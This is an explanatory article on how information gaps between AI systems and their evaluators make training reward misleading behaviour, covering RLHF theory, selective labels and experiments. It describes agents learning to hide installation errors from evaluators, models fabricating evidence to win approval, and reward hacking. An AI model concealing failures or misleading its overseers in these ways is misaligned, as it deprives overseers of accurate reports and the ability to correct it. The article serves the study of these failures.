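# Learning from Asymmetric Information: Decisions That Look Optimal and Mislead

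## How a decision can look optimal and still be wrong

A machine-learning system usually learns what counts as a good decision from people who rate its work, from people or programs that demonstrate the task, or from records of how earlier cases turned out. Any of these sources may contain different information from what the system has when it acts. A rater may see a tidy summary but not the work behind it, and a demonstrator may rely on something the system will never observe. The system can then learn a standard by which its decisions are the best available, even though other decisions would have been better for the people it is meant to serve. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

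### What each party knows

The system is whatever acts, such as a chatbot that answers a question or a program that advises a judge on whether to release a defendant before trial. An evaluator scores the system's actions. A teacher, either a person or another program, shows the system how to do the task. Records contain the outcomes of past cases, such as whether a released defendant came back to court.

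A chatbot with access to tools has every web page it opened and every error message it received, while its evaluator has the final answer, perhaps a log, and a guess about the rest. A teacher may do a task well by using information that the learner has no sensor to detect. Records contain only what somebody wrote down, about cases that had an outcome to record. Using an AI as the evaluator does not by itself remove these differences in information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that whatever a lower-level AI agent has seen becomes private information that its supervisor lacks, and that the agent typically explains a decision only after making it.

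Information is asymmetric when one side of a market knows more than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), gives the example of a borrower who knows more than the lender about his own creditworthiness. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the best-known case, the used-car market. Owners know whether their cars are good or bad but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so bad cars displace good ones from the market.

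Everyone in this market acts sensibly given what they know, yet trades that would have left both sides better off do not happen. Training can go wrong in much the same way, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the economists' terms to AI. For instance, it uses "moral hazard" where a system has information, or internal workings, that the person it acts for cannot observe. The analogy is imperfect because a car dealer has interests of his own, whereas a teacher who only wants to help can still leave a learner with the wrong lesson.

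### Learning from ratings and from examples

A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response, so Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy as the probability of each response given the prompt. A reward is a number for how good an action was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. The rules of chess determine the reward, but no rule determines how helpful an answer is, so developers estimate that from human judgments.

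Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of doing this. It starts with imitation learning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the language model learns to make those responses more probable. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the response to copy is a polite apology with a new deadline. Next, people compare pairs of responses, which is much easier than writing an ideal one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

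One comparison that Liu, Shi and Sun use concerns the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that positions can change and that it is good to check, and the rater preferred this answer. The reward model turns many such choices into scores, r, on the assumption that the chance of preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

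P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The calculation uses only the rater's choice. A rater who follows South African politics and one who merely liked the careful tone would produce the same label, and the reward model would learn from both that the answer was better.

Some systems learn only by imitation, and their training score measures how closely they match the teacher. For a program that predicts outcomes, the score is usually its accuracy on recorded cases.

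### Own measure, true value and regret

Let V(a) be the true value of an action a in a given situation, meaning how good it is for the people it should serve, whether or not anyone records it. Let M(a) be the system's own measure: the score by which developers train or judge it, such as a learned reward, an approval rate or accuracy on recorded cases. The error in the measure is E(a) = M(a) − V(a). A system that has learned its task perfectly, by its own measure, takes the action with the highest M. Regret is the true value lost by taking that action instead of the one with the highest V:

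regret = V(best) − V(chosen)

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, judge rules for deciding whom to treat by the same quantity, averaged over individuals. A distortion is a systematic difference between M and V that changes which action ranks highest.

Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 4. A measure that overstates both by 2 scores them 7 and 6. Both scores are wrong, but the system still picks A, so the regret is zero. A measure that overstates only B by 2 scores them 5 and 6. The system then picks B, which is worth 4, so the regret is 1. The second measure leads to the worse decision even though it is more accurate by the usual standard, with an average error of 1 rather than 2.

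Fernández-Loría and Provost illustrate the same reversal with two models that estimate how much a treatment would help one person. The true effect is positive. The model with the larger error estimates a positive effect and recommends treatment, while the model with the smaller error estimates a negative effect.

A line of algebra shows why. Since V = M − E,

regret = [M(best) − M(chosen)] + [E(chosen) − E(best)]

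The first bracket is never positive, because the system chose the action with the highest M. So the regret cannot exceed the error on the chosen action minus the error on the best one. With 2 added only to B, that difference is 2, and B leads by 1 in the measure, so the regret is 2 − 1 = 1. An error that is the same for every action cancels out of the difference. Comparison data could not reveal such an error, because shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the likelihood of the raters' choices unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun note.

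A policy that the evaluator overestimates is therefore not necessarily a bad choice. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) construct an optimal policy that the evaluator overestimates and a suboptimal one that the evaluator underestimates.

Uneven errors do occur in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely deployed program for enrolling patients in healthcare. An evaluation that used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs suggested that the program was well calibrated across racial groups. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care, so the cost figures, though accurate, understated need for Black patients only. When researchers used more direct measures of need, they found significant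 racial disparities in the predictions.

### Noise, programming errors and deception

Random noise also makes a measure wrong, and more data reduces it. Suppose that ratings scatter around the true values of 5 and 4 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With one rating per option, B comes out ahead about 36% of the time. With the average of a hundred ratings per option, B comes out ahead about once in 5,000 tries. Now suppose instead that every rater lacks some fact about B and therefore scores it 2 too high. One rating per option puts B ahead 64% of the time, and a hundred make it all but certain. Averaging removes the scatter and leaves the distortion in place, with more apparent confidence behind it. (Noise can also flatter the winner when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, an effect called the optimizer's curse, which has a different cause.)

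*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the standard division of such errors into three kinds. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample, and it shrinks as a representative sample grows. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the ideal solution. Optimisation error arises because the search ends before finding the best solution the model can represent. A mistaken objective is a further problem that would remain even if all three errors were zero.

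In the case of A and B, the code may do what the developers specified. The ratings arrive intact, the reward model fits them, and the policy maximises the learned reward. There may therefore be no programming error that the developers could remove by correcting the code.

Unlike deliberate deception, a distortion does not require intention. The two are easy to confuse because "deception" can refer to either. Lang and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some end other than the truth. This definition does not mention intention, and they use it when they call it deceptive inflation for a policy to score better by raising the evaluator's overestimate. Other work they cite includes intention in the definition. A software assistant could come to hide error messages simply because raters gave higher marks to logs without errors. The assistant would not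 need a plan or any representation of what the rater believes, though it may have them.

### Why more data and stronger optimisation need not help

The calculation with a hundred ratings shows that more data of the same kind can fail to correct the error. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF. When the evaluator's observations are a fixed function of what happened, a system that learns from unlimited comparisons still maximises how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. Data of a different kind, such as ratings from someone who saw the whole process, might help.

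Stronger optimisation can increase regret when the measure is wrong. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, commonly the one that imitation produced. Let M be the measure and τ the weight of the penalty. The policy that does best by the measure, after subtracting the penalty, multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(M/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Zeng and colleagues take this formula from the theory of discrete choice. Suppose the reference policy picks A and B equally often and the measure scores them 5 and 6. The trained policy picks B 56% of the time with τ = 4, 73% with τ = 1, and 98% with τ = 1/4. Each choice of B adds 1 to the regret, so expected regret rises from 0.50 before training to 0.98 with τ = 1/4. Under a correct measure, the same training would have reduced it to 0.02. The penalty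 limits the damage from a wrong measure, but it also limits the benefit from a correct one, and it doesn't show whether the measure is correct.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high training score goes together with real quality early in training, but later the policy reaches outputs unlike those in the training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger, "gold-standard" model.

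*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a large difference between the training score and the true reward in an experiment with legal reasoning models. Over about 15,000 scorings, the training score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the training score averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The training score rewarded surface features of the answers, so the experiment is evidence that a score can rise without any gain in quality. It does not show how often an information gap is the cause.

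Researchers disagree about how general the danger is. Maier and colleagues argue that under strong enough optimisation true value plausibly falls by default, possibly without limit, and they call for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes formal results in which the outcome depends, roughly, on whether extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme true values. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If extreme errors are rarer, a search for the highest score mostly finds actions that really are good.

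The conditional view seems safer. An error of 2 on both options is harmless under any amount of optimisation, so a nonzero error alone does not establish harm. But this objection does not refute Maier and colleagues' point that developers cannot predict how much optimisation will make a flawed measure start to fail.

### Four information gaps

The information needed to correct a distortion depends on who lacks what. An evaluator who sees only part of the system's work rewards how that part looks. When a learner imitates a teacher, the learner is the one missing information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of people showing a robot how to pick fruit. The robot has no sense of touch and has to rely on sight, and the demonstrations never include the exploring it would need to do to compensate. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) show in *Bridging the Imitation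 Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that such a learner ends up averaging over the choices the teacher would have made in situations the learner cannot tell apart.

Records are also incomplete when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova call this the problem of selective labels in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). The judge may also have acted on information that isn't in the file, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses.

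Once a system is in use, its decisions start to affect the data. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that some medical prediction models harm a group of patients after deployment, yet still distinguish patients with good outcomes from those with bad outcomes at least as well as before. As with selective labels, the data don't show what would have happened under a different decision, but here people judge the system on outcomes it helped to bring about.

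| Information gap | Who lacks what | Own measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sees too little | The evaluator lacks part of what the system saw or did | Ratings, learned reward |
| The teacher knows too much | The learner lacks information on which the teacher acted | Agreement with the teacher |
| Records exist only for some cases | The learner lacks outcomes for the cases that earlier decisions held back, and sometimes the reasons for those decisions | Accuracy on recorded cases |
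| The system's own actions shape the data | The system and the people who monitor it lack the outcomes that other actions would have produced | Accuracy after deployment |

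## When the evaluator sees less than the system

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment with human feedback in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave good marks to the wrong behaviour. They knew what they wanted the hand to do, but the video did not show enough for them to tell whether the hand had done it.

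Lang and colleagues built a mathematical theory of this kind of failure. They keep the usual assumptions of RLHF, including some generous ones about how consistently people choose, except that the evaluator doesn't see everything that happened.

### Observations, beliefs and choices

Let s be a sequence of states, such as everything that happens on a computer while an agent installs software. Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the sequence. Because of chance, a policy can produce different sequences on different runs. Its true value, V(π), is its average return.

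Consider first an evaluator who sees whole sequences. The Boltzmann model of choice, which is standard in RLHF, applies the reward model's formula to the true returns of two sequences:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β × [G(s) − G(s′)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β > 0 measures how reliable the evaluator is. Such an evaluator often errs when two sequences are almost equally good, but rarely when one is much better.

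The curve has an inverse, so a learner can infer returns from choices. With β = 1, a sequence that wins 73% of the time must have a return one point higher. Given unlimited comparisons, the learner recovers every difference in return, and therefore the whole function G up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so RLHF works in this idealised setting.

Now suppose that the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Different sequences may leave the same log. The evaluator therefore forms a belief, B(s′ | o), which is the probability that sequence s′ is what really happened, given the observation o. The theory allows any belief, sensible or not, as long as the probabilities add up to one. The evaluator still cares about what happened rather than about the log, and values each log at the return they expect given their belief. This gives the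 observed return:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

When a sequence s occurs, the evaluator sees its log, imagines the sequences that might have produced that log, and assigns s the average return of those sequences.

### What training then maximises

The standard algorithm has no place for any of this. It treats each choice as a comparison of the true returns of two sequences, when in fact the evaluator compared observed returns. If P is the rate at which the evaluator prefers s to s′, then inverting the curve gives

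ln[P / (1 − P)] = β × [G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)]

With s′ fixed as a reference, this equation gives every other sequence its observed return plus a constant. The learner ends up with G_obs and uses it as if it were G. It then trains the policy with the highest average observed return, M(π). (Lang and colleagues write J and J_obs for V and M.) Training therefore favours behaviour whose observable traces lead the evaluator to believe that good things happened.

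Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The result is the same, because the method still maximises an implicit reward that best fits the evaluator's choices, and that reward is again G_obs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can misjudge a sequence in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

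E⁺(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s) if this is positive, and otherwise 0

E⁻(s) = G(s) − G_obs(s) if this is positive, and otherwise 0

For any one sequence, at least one of the two is zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are their averages over the runs of policy π. Both averages can be positive, because the evaluator may overrate some runs and underrate others.

The two faults are defined by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and M are both higher than the reference's, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and scores it higher. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and V are both lower than the reference's, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but it does less good.

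The second fault is to correct the evaluator's underestimate when the truer picture is worth less than what the system gives up to provide it. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Instead the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, which leaves the advisor better informed and the project worse off. The name comes from an effect in psychology, in which people come to depend on outside rewards to keep working.

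### The theorem and its proof

The central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same sequence always leaves the same log. The theorem compares a "best" policy, which has the highest true value V but not the highest measure M, with a "trained" policy, which has the highest M but not the highest V. Relative to the best policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

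The proof takes only a few lines. For every sequence, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, as one can check by taking the cases of an overestimate, an underestimate and no error in turn. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

M(π) − V(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Write this equation once for the trained policy and once for the best one, subtract, and rearrange:

[E⁺(trained) − E⁺(best)] + [E⁻(best) − E⁻(trained)] = [M(trained) − M(best)] + [V(best) − V(trained)]

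Both brackets on the right are positive, because the trained policy scores higher on M and lower on V. So at least one bracket on the left is positive. If the first is positive, overestimation and the score have both risen, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation and true value have both fallen, which is overjustification.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state that the trained policy's net error, E⁺ − E⁻, must exceed the best policy's by at least the true value lost. This bound is the earlier equation for regret, with policies in place of actions and the error split into two parts.

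The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how large they are. It also holds only on average, so a trained policy may produce some overrated sequences less often than the best policy does, as long as the net effect is the opposite.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1. The agent can then stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that also discards error messages. Either attempt succeeds with probability p, and success is worth 10. A logged failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is the extra harm of hiding the failure from the evaluator.

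When CUDA installs successfully, the log shows this whichever command the agent used. When a normal attempt fails, the log contains an error message. When a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, which is the probability it assigns, after seeing this ambiguous log, to the agent having tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

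How suspicious must the evaluator be before hiding stops paying? The two kinds of attempt look the same when they succeed, so only failures matter. An open failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator knows it. After a hidden failure, the evaluator imagines a return of −4 − r with probability h, and a return of 1, from simply stopping, with probability 1 − h. The observed return is therefore

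h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r)

Hiding looks better than failing openly when 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which simplifies to

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks that four out of five such logs conceal a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures, because an error message confirms a failure, while the ambiguous log may still come from a success. The threshold does not depend on the probability of success, but it falls as r grows, because the same suspicion then counts more heavily against the log. At r = 5 it is one half.

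The table shows the three policies for p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True value V | Measure M if h = 0.5 | Measure M if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Trying openly has the highest true value, and the evaluator never misreads it, so its measured value equals its true value. With h = 0.5, training selects the hidden attempt instead. The hidden attempt's true value is 0.5 lower, but the evaluator overrates it by 1.5, so its measured value is 1 higher. With h = 0.9, training selects the right policy.

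If h is 5/6, both kinds of attempt score 3.5. The evaluator still overrates the hidden kind, but because that kind no longer scores higher, it is neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification. This is why the theorem requires that the best policy is not among the highest scorers.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in simulation. They fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choices between every pair of the eight possible sequences, then computed the best policy under that model. As they varied h and r, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. The simulated evaluator followed the Boltzmann model by construction, so this confirms the algebra but is not evidence about people.

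### When suspicion causes the fault

Evaluators should not necessarily be more suspicious as a result. Suppose that CUDA is hard to install. An attempt is worth making only if 10p exceeds 5(1 − p), so p must be above 1/3. With p = 0.1 and r = 1, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, compared with −2.5 for an open attempt and −3.4 for a hidden one.

With h = 0.5, the hidden attempt has the highest measure, as before. With h = 0.9, the open attempt does, at −2.5, compared with −4.4 for stopping. The agent now makes an attempt that will probably fail, because a visible error message shows the evaluator that the agent did not hide one. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5.

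Training doesn't select the right policy here at any level of suspicion. An agent that stops will always leave the ambiguous log, while one that makes a hidden attempt leaves it only when the attempt fails and otherwise leaves a log showing a success. So the hidden attempt scores higher than stopping for every h, as long as success is possible.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 1. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The agent can instead turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but gives the evaluator too much output to read, and this subtracts r from the reward when the installation succeeds. Let t, the evaluator's trust, be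 the probability that NumPy is also installed when the log contains only the line about Python.

The numbers below are for p = 0.5 and r = 1 and leave out the value of Python, which is the same for all three policies.

| After installing Python | True value V | Measure M if t = 0.9 | Measure M if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
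| Install NumPy, verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives the agent credit for an installation that never took place, so the agent does nothing. A distrustful one gives no credit without proof, so the agent pays for the proof. To find the point where one gives way to the other, compare the measure for stopping, 5t, with the measure for verbose logging, p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Verbose logging wins when

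t < [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5

which is 0.3 in this case. Default logging, the best policy, never wins. Stopping earns the credit of 5t on every run, whereas a default installation earns it only when it succeeds and otherwise leaves a visible failure.

The first of these outcomes also shows that the definition of overjustification covers more than its name suggests. With t = 0.9, the agent that stops shows deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overrates it by 4.5. The agent also meets the definition of overjustification, even though it has not justified anything. The evaluator underrates the default installation by 0.25 on average and never underrates stopping, which has a lower true value.

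In the simulations for this example, the trained policy matched the formula's prediction except in four settings, where the formula predicted stopping but the policy chose verbose logging. This is probably because the simulated reward model assigned one reward to each state. Such rewards can add up exactly to the observed return in the CUDA example, but not here, because how much a failure appears to lower the return depends on what the evaluator would otherwise have imagined.

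### Overrated but best, underrated but wrong

An evaluator can overrate the best policy and underrate a wrong one. Two examples from Lang and colleagues, with numbers added, show how. There are four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely.

In the first case, a is worth 10, b is worth −20, c is worth 6 and d is worth 4. The agent can reliably get a or c. To the evaluator, a appears to be worth −5, the average of 10 and −20, while c appears to be worth 5. Training therefore selects c, which is the wrong choice, with a regret of 4. The evaluator underrates c by 1 but a by 15, so the choice counts as overjustification under the theorem.

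In the second case, a is worth 10, b is worth 8, c is worth 2 and d is worth 0, but an agent that aims for a ends up with d half the time. Aiming for a is worth only 5, so b is the best choice. The evaluator values b at 9 because it might be a, and training selects b. The evaluator overrates this policy, but the regret is zero.

An audit that compared the chosen policy's score with its true value would flag a problem in the second case, although there is none. In the first case, it would find that the policy does better than its score. To find the regret, the auditor would also need to know about a, the policy that training rejected.

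Training can also reward an agent for concealing bad luck. In another example by Lang and colleagues, the start of each episode is random and outside the agent's control, and one possible start is very bad. From there, the agent can take a route that earns extra reward but reveals the bad start, or a direct route that leaves the evaluator unsure where the agent started. The trained policy takes the direct route and gives up the extra reward. If that start is very good instead, and the revealing route lowers the reward, the trained policy takes the revealing route anyway.

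### How much depends on the assumptions

A log file usually satisfies the assumption that observations are deterministic, but a reviewer who checks a random sample of an agent's work does not see the same thing each time. Suppose one sequence looks worth 5 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 2. A second sequence always looks worth 1, and a third always looks worth 0. With β = 1, the first beats the third 63% of the time, so the learner would infer that its return is 0.54 higher. The second beats the third 73% of the time, which implies a return 1 higher. These results suggest that the second sequence is better than the first, but the first wins 55% of their direct comparisons. No single return function fits all three results, so what RLHF learns will depend on which comparisons it gets.

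So the proof that training maximises M no longer applies when observations are random. The second half of the argument still holds. A policy with a higher M and a lower V than another must inflate or overjustify relative to that other policy, because the equations for the errors hold whether or not observations are random.

The theory also leaves out agents that report on their own work. In its model, observations depend only on what happened, but an AI that manages someone's savings could tell them the money is growing whether or not it is. This seems unlikely to make the problem smaller.

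**Boltzmann choices.** Real people do not calculate expected returns and then choose with a fixed amount of noise. Lang and colleagues accept this but regard the assumption as optimistic, since they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They support this with a case in which no pattern of choices would help. An agent has three actions, which normally lead to outcomes a, b and c. Outcome c is the best, but it looks the same as b to the evaluator, and the action that aims for it has a small chance of producing a instead. The learner has to give b and c the same reward, because the evaluator's choices cannot distinguish them. If that reward is higher than the reward for a, the agent does best by aiming for b, because that action earns the higher reward every time. If it is lower, the agent aims for a. The missing information alone is enough to leave the agent with no reason to aim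 for c.

People may also consider things that the model omits. In the usual version of the model, people compare what happened in two clips. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people also consider what they think the agent can do. A short road along a cliff is a good route for a skilled driver but a bad one for an agent that will later drift over the edge. In their experiment, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither. All then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious.

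After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with very high confidence. Still, the result is some evidence that people rate the same footage differently depending on what they believe about the agent. Lang and colleagues' theory allows for beliefs about what happened out of sight, but not for beliefs about what the agent will do after the clip ends.

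*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps. If the person chooses noisily, according to the Boltzmann model, and would make more mistakes with complete information, the assistant can have reason to withhold some of it. An agent that withholds information is therefore not necessarily exploiting its evaluator.

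**Beliefs about whole sequences.** Nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré replace these beliefs with beliefs about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true return adds up how much of each feature is present, weighted by how much the person cares about it. The observed return does the same with how much of each feature the person believes is present. This is more realistic, and it also extends the theory from evaluators who see too little to evaluators who understand too little. Someone may have every line of an attempted mathematical proof in front of them and still be wrong about whether it is correct. The split into overestimation and underestimation carries over unchanged, because it needs only a true return and an observed one. (Whether a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them is a further problem,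 and the answer is only sometimes.)

In the CUDA example, the evaluator did not know the agent's policy, so h stayed the same whichever policy the agent followed. But the correct value of h depends on the policy. It is 1 if the agent always makes a hidden attempt, because every ambiguous log then conceals a failure, and 0 if the agent always stops. With these values of h, and with p = 0.5 and r = 1, the formulas give the hidden attempt a measure of 3 and stopping a measure of 1, which are their true values.

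Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the evaluator knows the policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Over many runs, such an evaluator imagines each sequence exactly as often as it happens. They may still be wrong about single runs, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel, so M(π) = V(π) for every policy. The evaluator could even work out the average return from the policy itself, without seeing anything.

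Nobody knows a large neural network's policy in this sense, and Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can have well-calibrated beliefs with somewhat less knowledge, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The person can start from a range of possible policies, as long as the probabilities they give these policies are calibrated. If the policy changes between rounds, they also need to know the rule by which it changes. Their beliefs then stay calibrated even when the assistant interferes with what they see. The interference makes them less certain but does not mislead them on average.

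The condition about change seems the hardest to meet in RLHF, because training is meant to change the policy. Dandekar and colleagues suggest collecting preferences in rounds and showing evaluators a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before each one. That could help if the sample includes what evaluators normally can't see. Without such a correction, an evaluator's initially accurate belief can be wrong by the end of training. If early versions of an agent rarely hide errors, an evaluator who has learned this from experience will have a low h, which makes hiding errors advantageous to the agent.

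## Evidence from language models trained on human approval

Theorem 4.5 classifies the failures that can occur when an evaluator sees too little, but it does not show whether training real language models produces them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for such failures in an experiment with human evaluators. The evaluators approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, though hardly any more of it was correct. A re-examination in 2026 found serious problems with part of the experiment, and researchers now disagree about what the experiment shows.

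### More approval, the same correctness

One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems for which the model wrote Python programs. Both tasks have an independent standard of correctness. Readers without a time limit had already settled the QuALITY answers, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

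Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the questions about passages. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, and the general one on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

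The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions or problems, and evaluators were paid more for correct judgments.

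| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row is the false positive rate, which covers only cases that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

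The figures also show in which direction the evaluators erred. Approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected, which is the identity M − V = E⁺ − E⁻ again. The error rate is the sum of these two shares. Suppose that correctness did not change. For programs, the difference rose by 14.3 points and the sum by 14.4, so wrongly approved programs account for almost the whole increase in errors. For questions with the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8. Approval and overestimation both rose, so this is deceptive inflation relative to the model before reinforcement learning.

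Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Less effort does not explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

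The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case it fabricated economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for that problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to locate.

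When Wen and colleagues instead trained models with correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally meant to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they ran the original code for the questions with the general reward model and reproduced its result that the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even Wen and colleagues' published model from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time.

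The code turned out to cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether the shortened story was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no for about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story.

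Chandna and colleagues say the paper does not mention any of this. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the setup from it.

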